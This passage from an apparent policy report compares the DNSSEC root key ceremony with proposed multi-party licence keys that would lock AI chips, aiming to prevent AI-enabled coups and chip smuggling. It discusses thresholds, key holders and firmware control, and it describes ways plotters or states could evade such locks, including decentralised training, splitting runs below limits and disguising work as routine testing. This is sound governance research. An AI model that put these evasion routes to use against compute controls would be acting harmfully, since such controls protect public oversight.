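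A harmful change to an entry in the root zone needs the cooperation of PTI and Verisign, or a mistake that both overlook. Anyone can see the change, because the zone is public, and the operator of the affected domain would soon complain. PTI and Verisign could reverse it with another routine change. If they refused, the 2015 plan provides a slower remedy, in which ICANN's community conducts a review and can recommend taking the work away from PTI. IANA has a plan for transferring the key to a successor.

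The officers could respond only by refusing to sign Verisign's next set of keys. A refusal would come months too late and would endanger every other domain along with the one they wanted to help.

### Ukraine's request in 2022

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke the Russian domains .ru, .рф and .su. He also asked it to help revoke security certificates for websites under those domains and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. Göran Marby, then ICANN's chief executive, refused on 2 March, saying that ICANN had to remain neutral, that its policies did not let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative, and that it had no authority to impose sanctions.

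Fedorov wrote to ICANN because the crypto officers could not have given him what he wanted. If ICANN had agreed, PTI could have approved the deletion and Verisign could have signed the new zone without a ceremony, using a key that the KSK had already signed.

DNSSEC would even have helped enforce the deletion. The root zone contains signed proof of which names do not exist, so validating resolvers would have accepted that .ru was gone and rejected unsigned records showing that it still existed.

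The Russian domains stayed in the root because ICANN chose to follow its policies. PTI has a formal power of revocation, which ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) defines as rescinding responsibility for managing a domain. That power removes a domain's manager, but Ukraine wanted the domains themselves to stop working.

### Should one site leave the United States?

In spring 2025, *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, a message to a European mailing list, called for ICANN to move one of the two facilities to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland. It argued that keeping both in the US was poor redundancy for a system the whole world uses.

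PTI operates the KSK under a contract with ICANN, and the message identified section 4.2(b) of that contract as the obstacle. ICANN's *Naming Function Agreement* (2016), a draft from that July, has a similar clause under a different number. The clause requires PTI to work in the United States and to be able to show that "all primary operations and systems" will stay there. It would be hard to argue that a foreign site holding half the ceremonies was not primary, so ICANN would probably have to amend the clause. ICANN might be able to argue that the clause allows a reserve site, but a reserve site would lose the regular testing that comes from alternating between sites.

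The contract can change. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Initial Report* (2025), from the review under way when the message appeared, recommended removing references to specific DNSSEC policy from the contract. Such changes no longer need a US official's approval, but the 2015 plan was designed to leave ICANN's legal jurisdiction unchanged and to keep other changes to a minimum.

The best reason to move a site abroad is that PTI could still hold a normal ceremony there, with outsiders in the room, if the United States closed its borders or turned away particular officers. A foreign site would also survive a disaster or seizure that affected both American ones.

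Moving a safe to Geneva would do much less against a US court, because PTI would still be a Californian organisation and the court could give orders to its managers wherever the HSM was. Verisign, which signs the zone's contents, is American too. *Jurisdiction the Taboo Topic at ICANN*, an essay on ICANN's legal home, complains that US companies dominate the domain name business and so "hold the reins at ICANN". The essay treats this dominance as a separate issue from jurisdiction, and moving the safe would not affect it.

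A site abroad would also have drawbacks. Each site holds a complete copy of the key, so a second government would have a chance to seize a copy. PTI would need four safe controllers abroad who served only that site, and its staff would have to carry key material across a border without breaking the chain of custody. ICANN could escape US orders more fully by letting a separate foreign organisation run the new site, but then either organisation could misuse the key.

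On balance, a site outside the United States would be worth having in case borders close, as long as its supporters don't present it as protection from American law. Adding a third site would be better than moving one of the existing two, because PTI would still have two working facilities if the new host country became hostile.

### If resolver operators stopped trusting the key

ICANN cannot force anyone to trust the root key. The operator of a validating resolver can remove it in minutes, and names will still resolve. But the resolver will then accept forged answers for every domain, including signed ones.

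An operator could limit the damage by installing separate keys for individual top-level domains, such as .se and .br, so that the resolver could check names under those domains without relying on the root. Somebody would have to obtain each key safely and keep it up to date, because an outdated key would make every signed name under its domain fail.

A group of operators could go further and use a copy of the root zone that another organisation had signed with its own key. A stolen or misused KSK would then no longer affect them. They would have to agree on who should sign the copy and what to do when it differed from ICANN's. If two groups made different choices, the same name could lead to different websites depending on whose resolver a person used.

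If Google and Cloudflare removed the root key from their public resolvers, ICANN would have to respond, whereas one small provider doing the same would have little effect. A few large companies therefore have more power over the key than all 21 representatives. These companies would be reluctant to use that power, because their own users would lose protection first, and they would need strong evidence of misuse. An officer who reported a drilled box or a wrong bag number could provide some of that evidence.

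## How would shared keys over AI compute work?

Some researchers want advanced AI chips to stop working unless several independent parties keep signing permission for them to run. The parties would sign with a shared AI compute key that no company or government could use alone. Many of the parts already exist, but according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has built a prototype in which several parties jointly approve a training run. Ansari rates the idea "speculative", the lowest of four levels of readiness.

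### The danger of a single owner

People who seize power have usually needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The main worry, set out in the research group Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, is that if AI systems could do this work, a head of state or company executive with sole control of the best systems might not need those people. Running more AI workers takes more chips, so a shared lock on a very large cluster would force a would-be ruler to get other people's agreement again.

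A 2026 forum post, *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, argues that the danger has grown. Mythos, an Anthropic AI model with strong hacking abilities, reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. Anthropic responded by giving the defenders of critical systems access first. The post calls this a useful precedent but notes that it leaves a few private actors to decide who can prepare.

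A shared key over AI compute would block only some routes to a coup. Plotters might never have to seek the keyholders' approval if they needed only a few hundred chips or hid their work inside a company's ordinary licensed use.

Most published designs have other aims, such as disabling smuggled chips or helping rival states enforce a treaty. The aim affects who should hold the key. A national regulator could make a smuggled chip useless by refusing to license it, but would offer little protection against a president who can dismiss the regulator.

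### How a chip would ask for permission

The most detailed circuit design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across each chip, and each block does some essential job, such as routing data. A block gets its permission in four steps:

1. It generates a nonce, a random number that it will almost certainly never repeat, and sends it out through the chip's owner.
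2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and adds the licensed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip no longer computes correctly.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie made "off" the default because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a chip in a shielded building with no Internet connection. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

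Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) includes a sample licence, signed by a regulator, that lets one particular chip run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for such a chip, the licence would last just under seven days of continuous use. A licence could also set an expiry date and specify which software the chip may run, though Petrie leaves licences for particular models to future work.

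*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes these licences as temporary passwords and proposes that a chip with an expired licence either shut down or run at reduced capacity. RAND, an American research institute, proposed reduced capacity in 2024. According to Ansari, unlicensed chips under RAND's proposal would run at 1 percent of their normal performance.

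In Petrie's design, a chip's allowance of operations falls only when the chip is working and doesn't expire on a set date, so an owner could leave chips switched on but idle and save up their allowance for a crisis. To prevent this, the chip would need a trustworthy clock, or the authoriser would have to refuse to top up chips that had done little work.

The allowance also resets to zero each time the chip powers on, so after a blackout a data centre could not resume work until it had new licences, even if hospitals or power companies were relying on it.

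### Who signs, and how often

The authoriser would keep the private key away from the chips. Petrie recommends HSMs, encrypted backups in several places, and a quorum of independent parties. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, the chips that depend on it would stop working permanently. A thief with a copy could license chips without limit, and no update could make the chips reject those licences, because the public key is part of their circuits. Petrie therefore suggests a different key for each batch of chips.

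The chip could require a separate signature from each party, which would show who had approved a run. Alternatively, the parties' devices could jointly compute one signature from their shares of the key, without assembling the key. A joint signature usually hides who approved the run, but it would let the parties replace a holder without changing the chips, because the public key would stay the same.

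People could not approve every licence by hand. Petrie's calculations assume a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which makes two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. The holders would have to approve something more general, such as a certain cluster running for the coming week, and let automatic equipment sign the individual licences. The root's two keys divide the work in a similar way. Anyone who took over the automatic signer could misuse it until the holders' approval expired.

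The only dependable way to revoke permission is to stop renewing it. If a cluster had a week's allowance, its owner could keep using it for up to a week after the holders decided to stop renewing, and a coup could be over by then. Daily renewal would shorten the delay, but the holders would have to be reachable every day. If each of seven holders has a 0.8 chance of being available, as in the earlier illustration, they would fail to reach a quorum of three about once in four years with weekly renewal and nearly twice a year with daily renewal. Petrie prefers licences that last for days, which leaves time to repair a broken connection or bring the licences in on a storage device.

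### Running chips, unlocking models and changing the rules

A key could control the chips themselves, the models that run on them, or the rules in the chips' firmware (their built-in software).

| What the key controls | What the holders could stop by refusing to sign | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Running the chips | All work on those chips, once the allowance runs out | Work on chips without the lock |
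| Decrypting a model's weights | Loading that model onto another machine | Copies already in use, and other models |
| Changing the firmware | New rules, whether good or bad | Everything the present rules allow |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which would inspect everything that enters or leaves the chip. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and someone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. The guarantee processor could encrypt the weights as they leave the chip so that only approved devices could decrypt them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

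This would work well against thieves but less well against a plotter inside the company, who could keep using a model that was already running.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses dividing the model's computation among several parties instead, so that each would know when someone was using the model. The part at the central site would have to be very hard to imitate, or the other parties could train a replacement and run the model without that site.

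The firmware key matters most, because whoever can change the firmware may be able to remove the licence requirement. Requiring five signatures to run a cluster achieves little if one company can sign new firmware for it. Petrie's security blocks avoid this problem by checking licences in fixed circuits, but nobody can then correct a mistake in those circuits. According to Ansari, the H100 already checks its firmware's signature using keys fused into the chip at the factory. Nvidia presumably has sole control of the corresponding signing key.

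### Who would hold the keys?

The idea of joint approval came before the detailed designs. Ansari traces one version to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, in which a training run would start only after every required party had signed. The paper called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

Later proposals differ on who should sign:

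- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives each chip a budget of operations and leaves renewal to a central authority, which could use it as a pause button for AI development.
- *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests periodic authorisation by the company that provides the compute. That might catch smugglers, but it would not restrain the company itself.
- Petrie leaves the decision open, and mentions domestic regulators or countries that have signed an agreement.
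- Petrie and colleagues allow for anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, and say the devices could require several states' approval for large new training runs.

In these proposals, companies, regulators and governments hold the keys, and individual volunteers have no role. None of the proposals seems to cite the root key ceremony. Ansari offers the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons as the precedent for joint approval.

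### When the holders disagree

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how a few powerful states could share control of the firmware. Every state would have to sign a change to the rules. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, and the chips would lock if nothing replaced it. The expiry forces everyone to update, but it also lets any one state threaten to shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version.

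If an extension needs too few signatures, a state can cheat. Suppose three states agree on stricter rules, but any one of them can extend the old ones. One state could secretly sign an extension and keep using the old rules in a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring two signatures would stop a state from cheating alone, but two states could then refuse to sign extensions until the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that it could not issue two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

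Aarne and Petrie also consider voting. If new rules need five of seven votes, a state must control three votes to block them. (Their formula gives two, but the other five votes would then be enough to pass the rules.) They expect major states to insist on a veto in any case.

They suggest that a licence to run chips could be valid with a signature from any one of several major states. A country could then lose the use of its chips only if all those states refused to sign. But this would not prevent a coup in one of those states, because its government could license its own cluster.

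No threshold can both restrain a government and protect it from a hostile shutdown. If the government has enough votes to license its own chips, the key cannot restrain it, and if it has too few, the others can switch its chips off. Requiring one signature from outside the country might be a reasonable compromise. A plotter would then need a foreign accomplice, and a hostile shutdown would happen only if every outside holder refused to sign. The arrangement would fail if the outside holders were all allies or all rivals of the government, so they would have to be chosen carefully.

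Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many states will not accept a system that gives someone else that power over them. Researchers have suggested dividing the power among several jurisdictions but have not worked out the details.

### What chips could do by 2026

The H100 can prove to a remote computer which firmware it is running, and it counts its own operations. But its counters are meant for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a lock. Frontier training uses thousands of chips together, but Petrie and colleagues reported in 2025 that the protected mode of existing AI chips did not yet work across several chips at once. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would allow this.

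Licences that unlock hardware already exist. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers activate extra processor features. The difficulty is making such a lock withstand an owner who has the chip in a laboratory, a large budget and a strong reason to break it.

In 2024 Petrie thought that, in the best case, licences enforced by firmware could be in use within 12 months and a stronger hardware version in two to four years. In April 2026 Ansari still listed hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that need research, and cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. For joint approval, researchers also have to settle how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

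There may be quicker routes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers retrofitted hardware, firmware and software as well as new chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes monitoring existing machines with ordinary components, along with guards and inspections. Monitoring could reveal a forbidden run but would not by itself stop one.

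### What the law required

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Ansari, the Act relies on the developers' own figures, and none of the jurisdictions studied had an independent technical way to check such figures.

In the United States, the closest measure was the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026. Press accounts of the bill seem to conflict. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that it would mandate location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) ("Chip Security Act passes US House Foreign Affairs Committee") reported that it would not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown.

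The committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted a chip, but periodic inspections of the buyer's site would qualify. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it.

The semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer the reporters' questions. Even if Foster is right, his account is only about locating a chip, which is much easier than preventing its owner from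 using it.

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include the bill in the annual defence legislation, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the package. The committee's version would not create a shared key, but it would direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

### Ways around the lock

Chips already in use would not have the new circuits. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued for four years and every new chip had a lock, the older chips would make up only about 4 percent of the total. But they would still have as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips had at the start, which could be plenty for a plotter who managed to gather them.

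Developers can also spread training over many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across continents at ordinary Internet speeds. These models are far smaller than the largest ones, but the methods are improving. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking Internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for hidden training. Each step would make the system more intrusive, and skilled operators might disguise their traffic.

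Another difficulty is that the key holders would approve a computation without knowing its purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, where the chip cannot distinguish a user who wants to repair them from one who wants to exploit them. A coup planner could likewise request two weeks of computation and describe it as routine software testing. Limiting the licence to an approved model with safeguards would help, but the holders would then depend on those safeguards.

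The key holders also need to trust the lock. A manufacturer or government could hide a flaw in it, and existing secure processors have a history of accidental flaws. Aarne and Petrie propose open designs, outside observers in the factories and destructive tests of about one device in a thousand. If an attacker had tampered with 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. Two rival blocs could also each supply a processor, and the device would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed. Ansari argues for a more modest standard, in which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. That may be enough between states, which can respond to a violation, but it is less reassuring if the violator needs only a few days to achieve its aim.

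Finally, the holders could abuse the key, for example by throttling a rival's models or censoring a use they dislike. Aarne and Petrie would put the locks only on specialised AI chips, not personal devices, and would always allow small computations and certain approved models. They concede that this guarantee would be very hard to build into early versions. Until it exists, people who depend on the chips would have to rely on the holders' restraint and the difficulty of assembling a quorum.

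## Which features of the root key ceremony would suit AI compute keys?

Designers of an AI compute key could borrow most of the ceremony's safeguards, including the ban on insiders, the separate recovery shares, the slow turnover of holders and the published record. They should not copy the low signing threshold or the practice of keeping the volunteers' cards in the operator's safe. Those two features keep the root signed even when volunteers stay away, but a compute key is useful only if its holders can stop something. Most of this comparison is inference, and points that others have already made are attributed to them.

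### Individuals or institutions

The root key's trusted community representatives are individuals, and IANA publishes their names and countries. This works because their own reputations help people trust the key, and an engineer who sees a wrong number on a tamper-evident bag can object immediately.

The governments, regulators and companies that would hold most of the proposed compute keys have the advantage of lawyers, technical staff and people on duty at all hours. But a president who can dismiss the head of an agency can probably get the agency's signature. Splitting an institution's vote among several people may not prevent this. Aarne and Petrie considered letting each state divide its votes among independent representatives, but thought states would be tempted to make them vote as a bloc.

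A workable arrangement would have several institutions each appoint one named person for a fixed term, with no power to dismiss that person over a decision. Many countries treat judges this way.

The exclusion rule would have to cover more people than the root's does, because a compute key would have more insiders: the operator of the signing equipment, the chip's maker, the cluster's owner and any developer who rents it. Employees of rival developers would also be unsuitable, because a competitor could profit from a refused licence, whereas nobody makes money when a root ceremony fails. If the key is meant to prevent a coup, anyone whose salary or security clearance comes from the government in question is also an insider.

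Unfortunately, many of the people who understand large training runs have worked for one of these companies. The holders could take advice from them without giving them a card.

### Thresholds and successors

Separate thresholds for signing and recovery also make sense for compute keys, because signing is routine and recovery should be rare. But the root's three-of-seven threshold seems too low for signing a licence, since five holders would have to refuse in order to block it. A low threshold suits the root because a missed signature could hurt everyone, while routine signing is harmless. With compute, a wrongful approval might be worse than a missed one, and a five-of-seven rule would let any three holders block it.

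Requiring all seven holders to agree would go too far. Aarne and Petrie point out that if every party must agree to a new restriction, the party most tolerant of risk decides how strict the rules are. Licences grant permission instead, so requiring unanimity would let the most cautious or stubborn holder decide for everyone.

Recovery matters more for compute keys than for the root key, because chips of Petrie's design could never switch to a new key. Under IANA's key management policy, a new root key may not enter service until copies have safely reached every active facility, and staff must treat the key as compromised if the chain of custody breaks on the way. A chip maker should wait for the same confirmation before it manufactures the first chip.

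The backup pool would be worth having too. Backups for the root key ceremony can easily step in at once because the job is mostly to watch. Holders of compute keys might have to make decisions, so their backups would need training, preferably on invented requests so that fewer people see the secret ones.

Replacing holders slowly, as IANA does, would also delay a takeover of a compute key. If one seat changed hands each year and signing required five of seven holders, a government that controlled every new appointment would need five years to install a quorum, or three years if signing required only three holders.

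### Scripts, sites and emergencies

ICANN can film the ceremony because almost nothing in the room is secret. A compute key would need a different kind of record, at least for the computing work. The technology site BTW Media argues that the ceremony's form matters less than its accountability, and that a quiet automated process can be well governed if it has the same separation of powers, evidence and conditions for stopping. Compute holders could publish the date, the cluster, the length of each licence and the number of votes, but withhold the description of the work.

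Such a list is useful only if it is complete. Petrie and colleagues note that it is harder to prove that nobody issued a licence than that somebody did, because the licence itself is proof that it was issued. Chips could reject any licence that does not appear in a public log. Several web browsers already apply a similar rule to websites' security certificates.

A second site would also protect a compute key against fires and jammed safes, but one government could seize the key if both sites were in its country and each stored the whole key. The designers could instead divide the key among three countries, so that devices in any two of them would have to work together to compute each signature. The chips could then keep running after a fire at one site, and a raid on one site would not expose the key.

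The root ceremony is a weaker model for rehearsing emergencies. IANA's policy requires written emergency procedures but does not mention practising them, and ICANN seems to have worked out much of its 2020 arrangement during the emergency itself. ICANN had about three months, but the holders of a weekly licence would have days, so they should practise for blackouts, missing quorums and forged demands for urgent approval.

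### Judging work that outsiders cannot see

A crypto officer never has to decide whether a signature is a good idea. The officers check the procedure, and the result becomes public.

Holders of AI compute keys could face a much vaguer task. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that stakeholders approve or deny renewals based on "current risk levels", the developer's legal status or its compliance with safety protocols. Seven honest people could easily disagree about the level of risk, and if the work is secret, outsiders could not tell who was right.

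The best reply is to ask the holders narrower questions. They could confirm that the requester owns the cluster, that the chips run approved firmware, that the planned computation stays below a limit and that the developer has passed an audit, a condition that Petrie and colleagues suggest. They could do so without seeing the work itself. In that design, the processors guarding the chips could certify that a model took less than a given amount of computation without revealing the exact figure. They could also run a safety test that hides the model from the testers and the questions from the developer. Researchers have built a prototype of such a test on existing hardware.

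Developers could still get around narrow questions. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could train several specialised networks separately, each below the limit, and combine them into a larger system. The chips could not easily detect this, though the combined system would probably perform worse than a single large model.

A more serious problem is that someone planning a coup might satisfy every item on the list. The auditors and whoever wrote the list would then have to make the hard judgements. This still seems better than letting seven people rule on each secret project, because the public can argue about a list in advance.

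### Holders worth threatening

The people who guard a compute key would be much more attractive targets than those who guard the root key. A thief with the root key could deceive chosen victims, but one with a compute key could run a cluster worth billions of dollars for as long as its chips lasted. Kidnapping a crypto officer yields a metal key to a box in a guarded building. If compute key holders kept their own cards, a kidnapper could take the cards themselves, which would be more useful.

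This probably rules out unpaid volunteers who are responsible for their own safety. People holding compute keys would need protection and a salary, ideally paid for by a fund that neither the operator nor the cluster's owner controls. Bodyguards also create a risk, because a government that protects all seven holders knows where to arrest them. It would be safer if the holders lived in different countries.

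The key holders' cards could have a second PIN that appears to work but raises an alarm, which is impossible at the root, where every card has the same published PIN. Keeping the holders' names secret would probably not stop an intelligence service from finding them, and it would prevent the public from checking whether the holders were independent.

### Decisions that cannot wait

IANA's policy requires PTI to be able to arrange a ceremony at 30 days' notice. A data centre that lost its licences in a power cut could not wait that long.

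Exempting ordinary work would leave the holders with fewer urgent decisions. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign popular models and common workloads as safe, so that most chips running finished models would need no further licence. Aarne and Petrie raise the possibility that a veto could apply only to chips used for research and development. The holders would then decide mainly about new development, where a few days' delay is expensive but seldom dangerous.

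However, the exemption fits badly with the aim of preventing a coup, because plotters might not need to train anything if they could run enough copies of an existing model. Exempting only small clusters would solve most of this problem, and a small cluster might well be enough for a hospital. Petrie and colleagues also warn that a model whose approval can't be revoked may turn out to be dangerous long after its release.

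### Owners who cannot walk away

Resolver operators can reject the root key if it is misused, which is a check on ICANN. Holders of AI compute keys would not face this check, because the lock on a cluster is designed to resist the cluster's owner, who therefore could not reject a misused key.

Aarne and Petrie describe one possible protection, a "ratchet" that lets the rules become looser but never stricter. Someone buying a chip would then know the strictest rules the holders could impose, but nobody could tighten the rules after discovering a new danger. As a milder protection, the holders could commit to issuing a permanent licence on a set date unless several legislatures voted to continue the scheme.

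The owner also has plenty of time alone with the chips, whereas someone attacking the root's HSMs must first break into the building. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* argues that attacks on licensing firmware might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat across thousands of chips. If so, an owner would do better to steal the signing key or corrupt its holders, because one success would unlock every chip. For early systems, Petrie and colleagues suggest relying on locks, tamper-evident seals, sensors and cameras. Inspectors at a data centre might then spend their visits comparing serial numbers, much as crypto officers do at the root key ceremony.

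### No known test by a determined state

No government has publicly been caught trying to subvert the ceremony, so its clean record is weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attempt. Aarne and Petrie propose giving security researchers randomly selected devices to attack. An operator could also test its people by having someone offer them bribes or send them forged court orders, though no exercise can reproduce a state's power to arrest them.

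A lock doesn't have to be unbreakable to deter a state. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI development. Each values keeping the agreement at 1 and winning an AI race at W, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability c. If it doesn't, the side that cheated first wins with probability q. Cheating pays only if

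W × (1 − c) × q > 1.

With W = 1.5 and c = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.74. Fast detection keeps q low because the other side can respond before the cheat gains much of a lead. But the threshold depends heavily on W, and falls to 0.56 if a state values winning at 2. The model fits rival states better than coup plotters, who may care little about preserving the present arrangement.

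### A licence for 90 days or for 7

In one possible scheme, any three of seven holders can renew a cluster's licence, and the chips have a reliable clock. Like PTI, the holders need some margin in case a meeting fails, so they sign each 90-day licence 14 days before the old one expires, and each 7-day licence two days before.

| | 90-day licence | 7-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| Longest an abuse could continue after approval | 104 days | 9 days |
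| Delay before a refusal at a renewal meeting takes effect | 14 days | 2 days |
| Average delay if the objection arises at a random time | 59 days | 5.5 days |
| Meetings a year | 4 | 52 |
| Meetings a year for each holder, if four attend each one | 2.3 | 30 |

The 104 days consist of the 14 left on the old licence and the 90 on the new one. That could be long enough to carry out a coup or even finish a large training run. Nine days may also be too long. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie thought it implausible that a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, but their judgement doesn't extend to periods of several days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes licences for a fixed amount of computation, which would limit the size of an abuse instead of its length.

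Few people could fly to a meeting 30 times a year, so the holders of a weekly licence would probably have to sign from secure offices near their homes. They would lose the shared room where the root's officers can inspect the seals and watch each other.

Raising the threshold to five of seven makes the timetable harder to keep. If each holder has a 0.8 chance of being available, as in the earlier illustration, 15 percent of first attempts would fail. That is about three failures in five years for the 90-day licence and nearly eight a year for the weekly one. If signing near home raised each holder's availability to 0.95, the weekly licence would fail about once in five years. These figures assume that absences are independent, so failures could be more frequent if a network failure or public holiday kept several holders away at once.

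Holders of compute keys could approve weekly licences while meeting only once a quarter by signing in batches, as PTI does for Verisign. At each meeting, they could sign 13 approvals, each dated for a different week. An independent custodian would release one each week unless three holders objected, so their objection would take effect within seven days.

The custodian would become a new weak point, because they could ignore objections and keep the cluster running for the rest of the quarter, or withhold approvals to help a rival. IANA's policy offers a limited precedent for holding signatures back. If PTI signs unusually far ahead, it must hold back the extra signatures until they are within 180 days of expiring. In a normal quarter, however, Verisign receives the signatures for all nine slots together, so the officers have no weekly opportunity to object.

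A single licence could also cover every chip in the world. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a "soft pause" in industrial hardware that could cut global computing power by 90 to 99 percent, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025). If all chips depended on the same signature, the key holders could not favour one chip owner over another. But refusing to sign would do so much harm that they might never dare to do it.

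### Who keeps the cards

The delays in the table assume that the holders' refusal stops the renewal. If the signing operator kept the cards in its own safe, as PTI does, it could drill open the boxes and renew the licence without the holders. They would still be witnesses, but the evidence would be of little use after a successful coup, and while they might discover the damage within days if they met weekly, it could take three months if they met quarterly.

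If the holders kept the cards, the operator could not sign alone. The signing device should still stay in the operator's safe, so that the holders could not sign alone either, and thieves who stole enough cards would also have to break into the building. But with a five-of-seven rule, losing three cards would stop the cluster until somebody used the recovery shares, so other people in other places should hold those shares.

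A veto like this would be too risky for the root, but designers of compute keys could use one if they made refusal less harmful. For example, a cluster whose licence had lapsed might still run a few approved models on a small number of chips, but not train new ones. Early versions would probably lack such a fallback, so their designers might have to choose between a veto that could do real damage and the weaker check used at the root.

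### What the comparison settles

If the keys are meant to restrain the cluster's owner or a government, the holders should keep the cards, a minority of them should be able to block a licence, and approval should lapse within days. If they are meant to disable smuggled chips, a regulator could keep the cards and renew licences quarterly, because a mistaken shutdown would be a bigger worry than a dishonest regulator. In either case, copying the quorum alone would achieve little, because the root relies on many overlapping controls, as ICANN (2023) stresses.

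The ceremony offers no guidance on how large a cluster should be before it needs a licence, or on how much economic harm a refusal may cause. It also doesn't show whether the lock on the chips would hold, and Ansari finds that engineers have hardly examined the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on. The hardest institutional question is who should appoint the holders. ICANN could choose the root's representatives itself because they have so little power, but governments and AI companies would fight over seats that could shut down a cluster.
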